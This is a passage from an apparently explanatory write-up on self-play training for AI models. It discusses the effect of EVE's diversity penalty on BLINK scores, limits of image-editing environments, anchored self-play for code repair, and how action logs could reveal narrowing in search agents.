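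Heng and colleagues ran the loop with and without this penalty. The table gives scores on BLINK, a visual perception test on which the untrained model scored 65.02.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 65.44 | 65.49 | 66.81 |
| Without the penalty | 63.23 | 63.18 | 64.80 |

They attribute the lower scores to repetitive transformations. This is an inference, because they published variety measurements only for the full method. The timing also doesn't fit gradual narrowing particularly well. The gap was already 2.2 points after the first round and 2.0 points after the third, whereas a proposer that became more repetitive each round would normally fall further behind. Without the penalty, the model still improved slightly on the average of four benchmarks, from 68.79 to 69.40, compared with 70.48 for the full method.

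In the full method, the programs became less alike over the rounds in both wording and embeddings, and so did the edited images. The image result is the most convincing, because the reward compares only the text of the programs. Heng and colleagues also show a program that combines rotation with mirroring, an operation missing from the four starting examples.

### What the environment contributes

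*EVE*'s environment supplies photographs and many image operations, which give the proposer material that its weights alone wouldn't provide. It also limits tasks to two formats, and every difference between tasks has to come from editing a flat image. The model's overall score levelled off at about 68.7 in the fourth and fifth rounds. Heng and colleagues acknowledge that image edits can't express much about physical common sense, and suggest adding three-dimensional scenes or the code behind user interfaces.

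Software repair has a different limitation, because the environment can check a fix but not whether the bug resembles those that people write. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a model creates bugs and then fixes them, and unit tests check the repairs. Stash reports that the basic version of this loop made the model worse at fixing human-written bugs. Rewarding the model for creating bugs similar to 900 reference bugs reversed the decline, with a score of 36.1% compared with 29.1%. If that summary is right, the tests ensured that the tasks were valid but didn't keep them close to the work the model was meant to learn.

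Search agents can draw on much more material. *Search Self-Play* (Lu et al., 2026) trains a proposer and a solver together and reports improvements on a range of benchmarks without supervision. But a large environment doesn't guarantee a wide range of skills. An agent could ask for the birthplace of a different painter every time and still follow the same steps in each search, and benchmark gains alone wouldn't reveal this repetition.

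An agent that searches, opens pages or edits files leaves a log of its actions, which makes narrowing easier to detect. Researchers could compare these logs across rounds, as Li and colleagues compare solver programs. The painter questions would produce similar logs, while a task that required the agent to reconcile two conflicting sources would produce a noticeably different one. Open-ended writing leaves no comparable record, so the same model may have to judge whether two requests call for different skills.
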